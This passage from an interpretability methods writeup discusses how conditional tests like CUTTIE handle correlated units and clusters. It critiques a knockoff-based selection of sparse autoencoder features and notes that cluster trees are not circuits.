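If two units are exact copies, neither carries any information beyond the other. Both could have an AUC of 0.99 for "truck", and a conditional test would still not reject the null hypothesis for either one. The test can detect near-copies in principle, but it needs much more data. If two units have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance in one is left after predicting it from the other, so detecting a weak effect takes roughly five times as many inputs as it would if the units were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.99, it takes about 50 times as many.

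Testing clusters helps when units are correlated. In another version of the simulation, four pairs of relevant units each had a correlation of 0.9. CUTTIE detected nearly every pair at every sample size, but it needed at least 2,000 sequences for activation scores and 4,000 for relevance scores to detect the individual units reliably. If CUTTIE rejects the null hypothesis for a cluster but not for either of the two clusters below it, those two may share the same information, or there may be too little data to tell them apart.

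A unit that fails a conditional test may still be related to the outcome. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested 512 sparse autoencoder features from a small language model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method gives each feature a *knockoff*, an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no information of its own about sentiment. It then trains a classifier on both and selects features whose weights are much larger than their knockoffs'. It selected 129 features at a false discovery rate of 10%.

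The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, because a feature that detects praise perfectly could fail if several others detect it too. Enkhbayar also suggests that features are misleading if their knockoffs received larger weights, but a feature that adds nothing is as likely as its knockoff to get the larger weight. The method relies on this when it uses the number of knockoffs with much larger weights than their features to estimate how many of the selected features are false discoveries.

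The tree places units near each other when their scores rise and fall together, which is easy to misread as one unit feeding into another. Every unit in a tree belongs to the same layer, so moving from a large cluster to a smaller one narrows down where the information is but doesn't follow the network's computation. The "carton" circuit does follow it, by tracing weights from one layer to the next. CUTTIE could help choose which units to include in such a circuit, but someone would still have to trace the connections between them.
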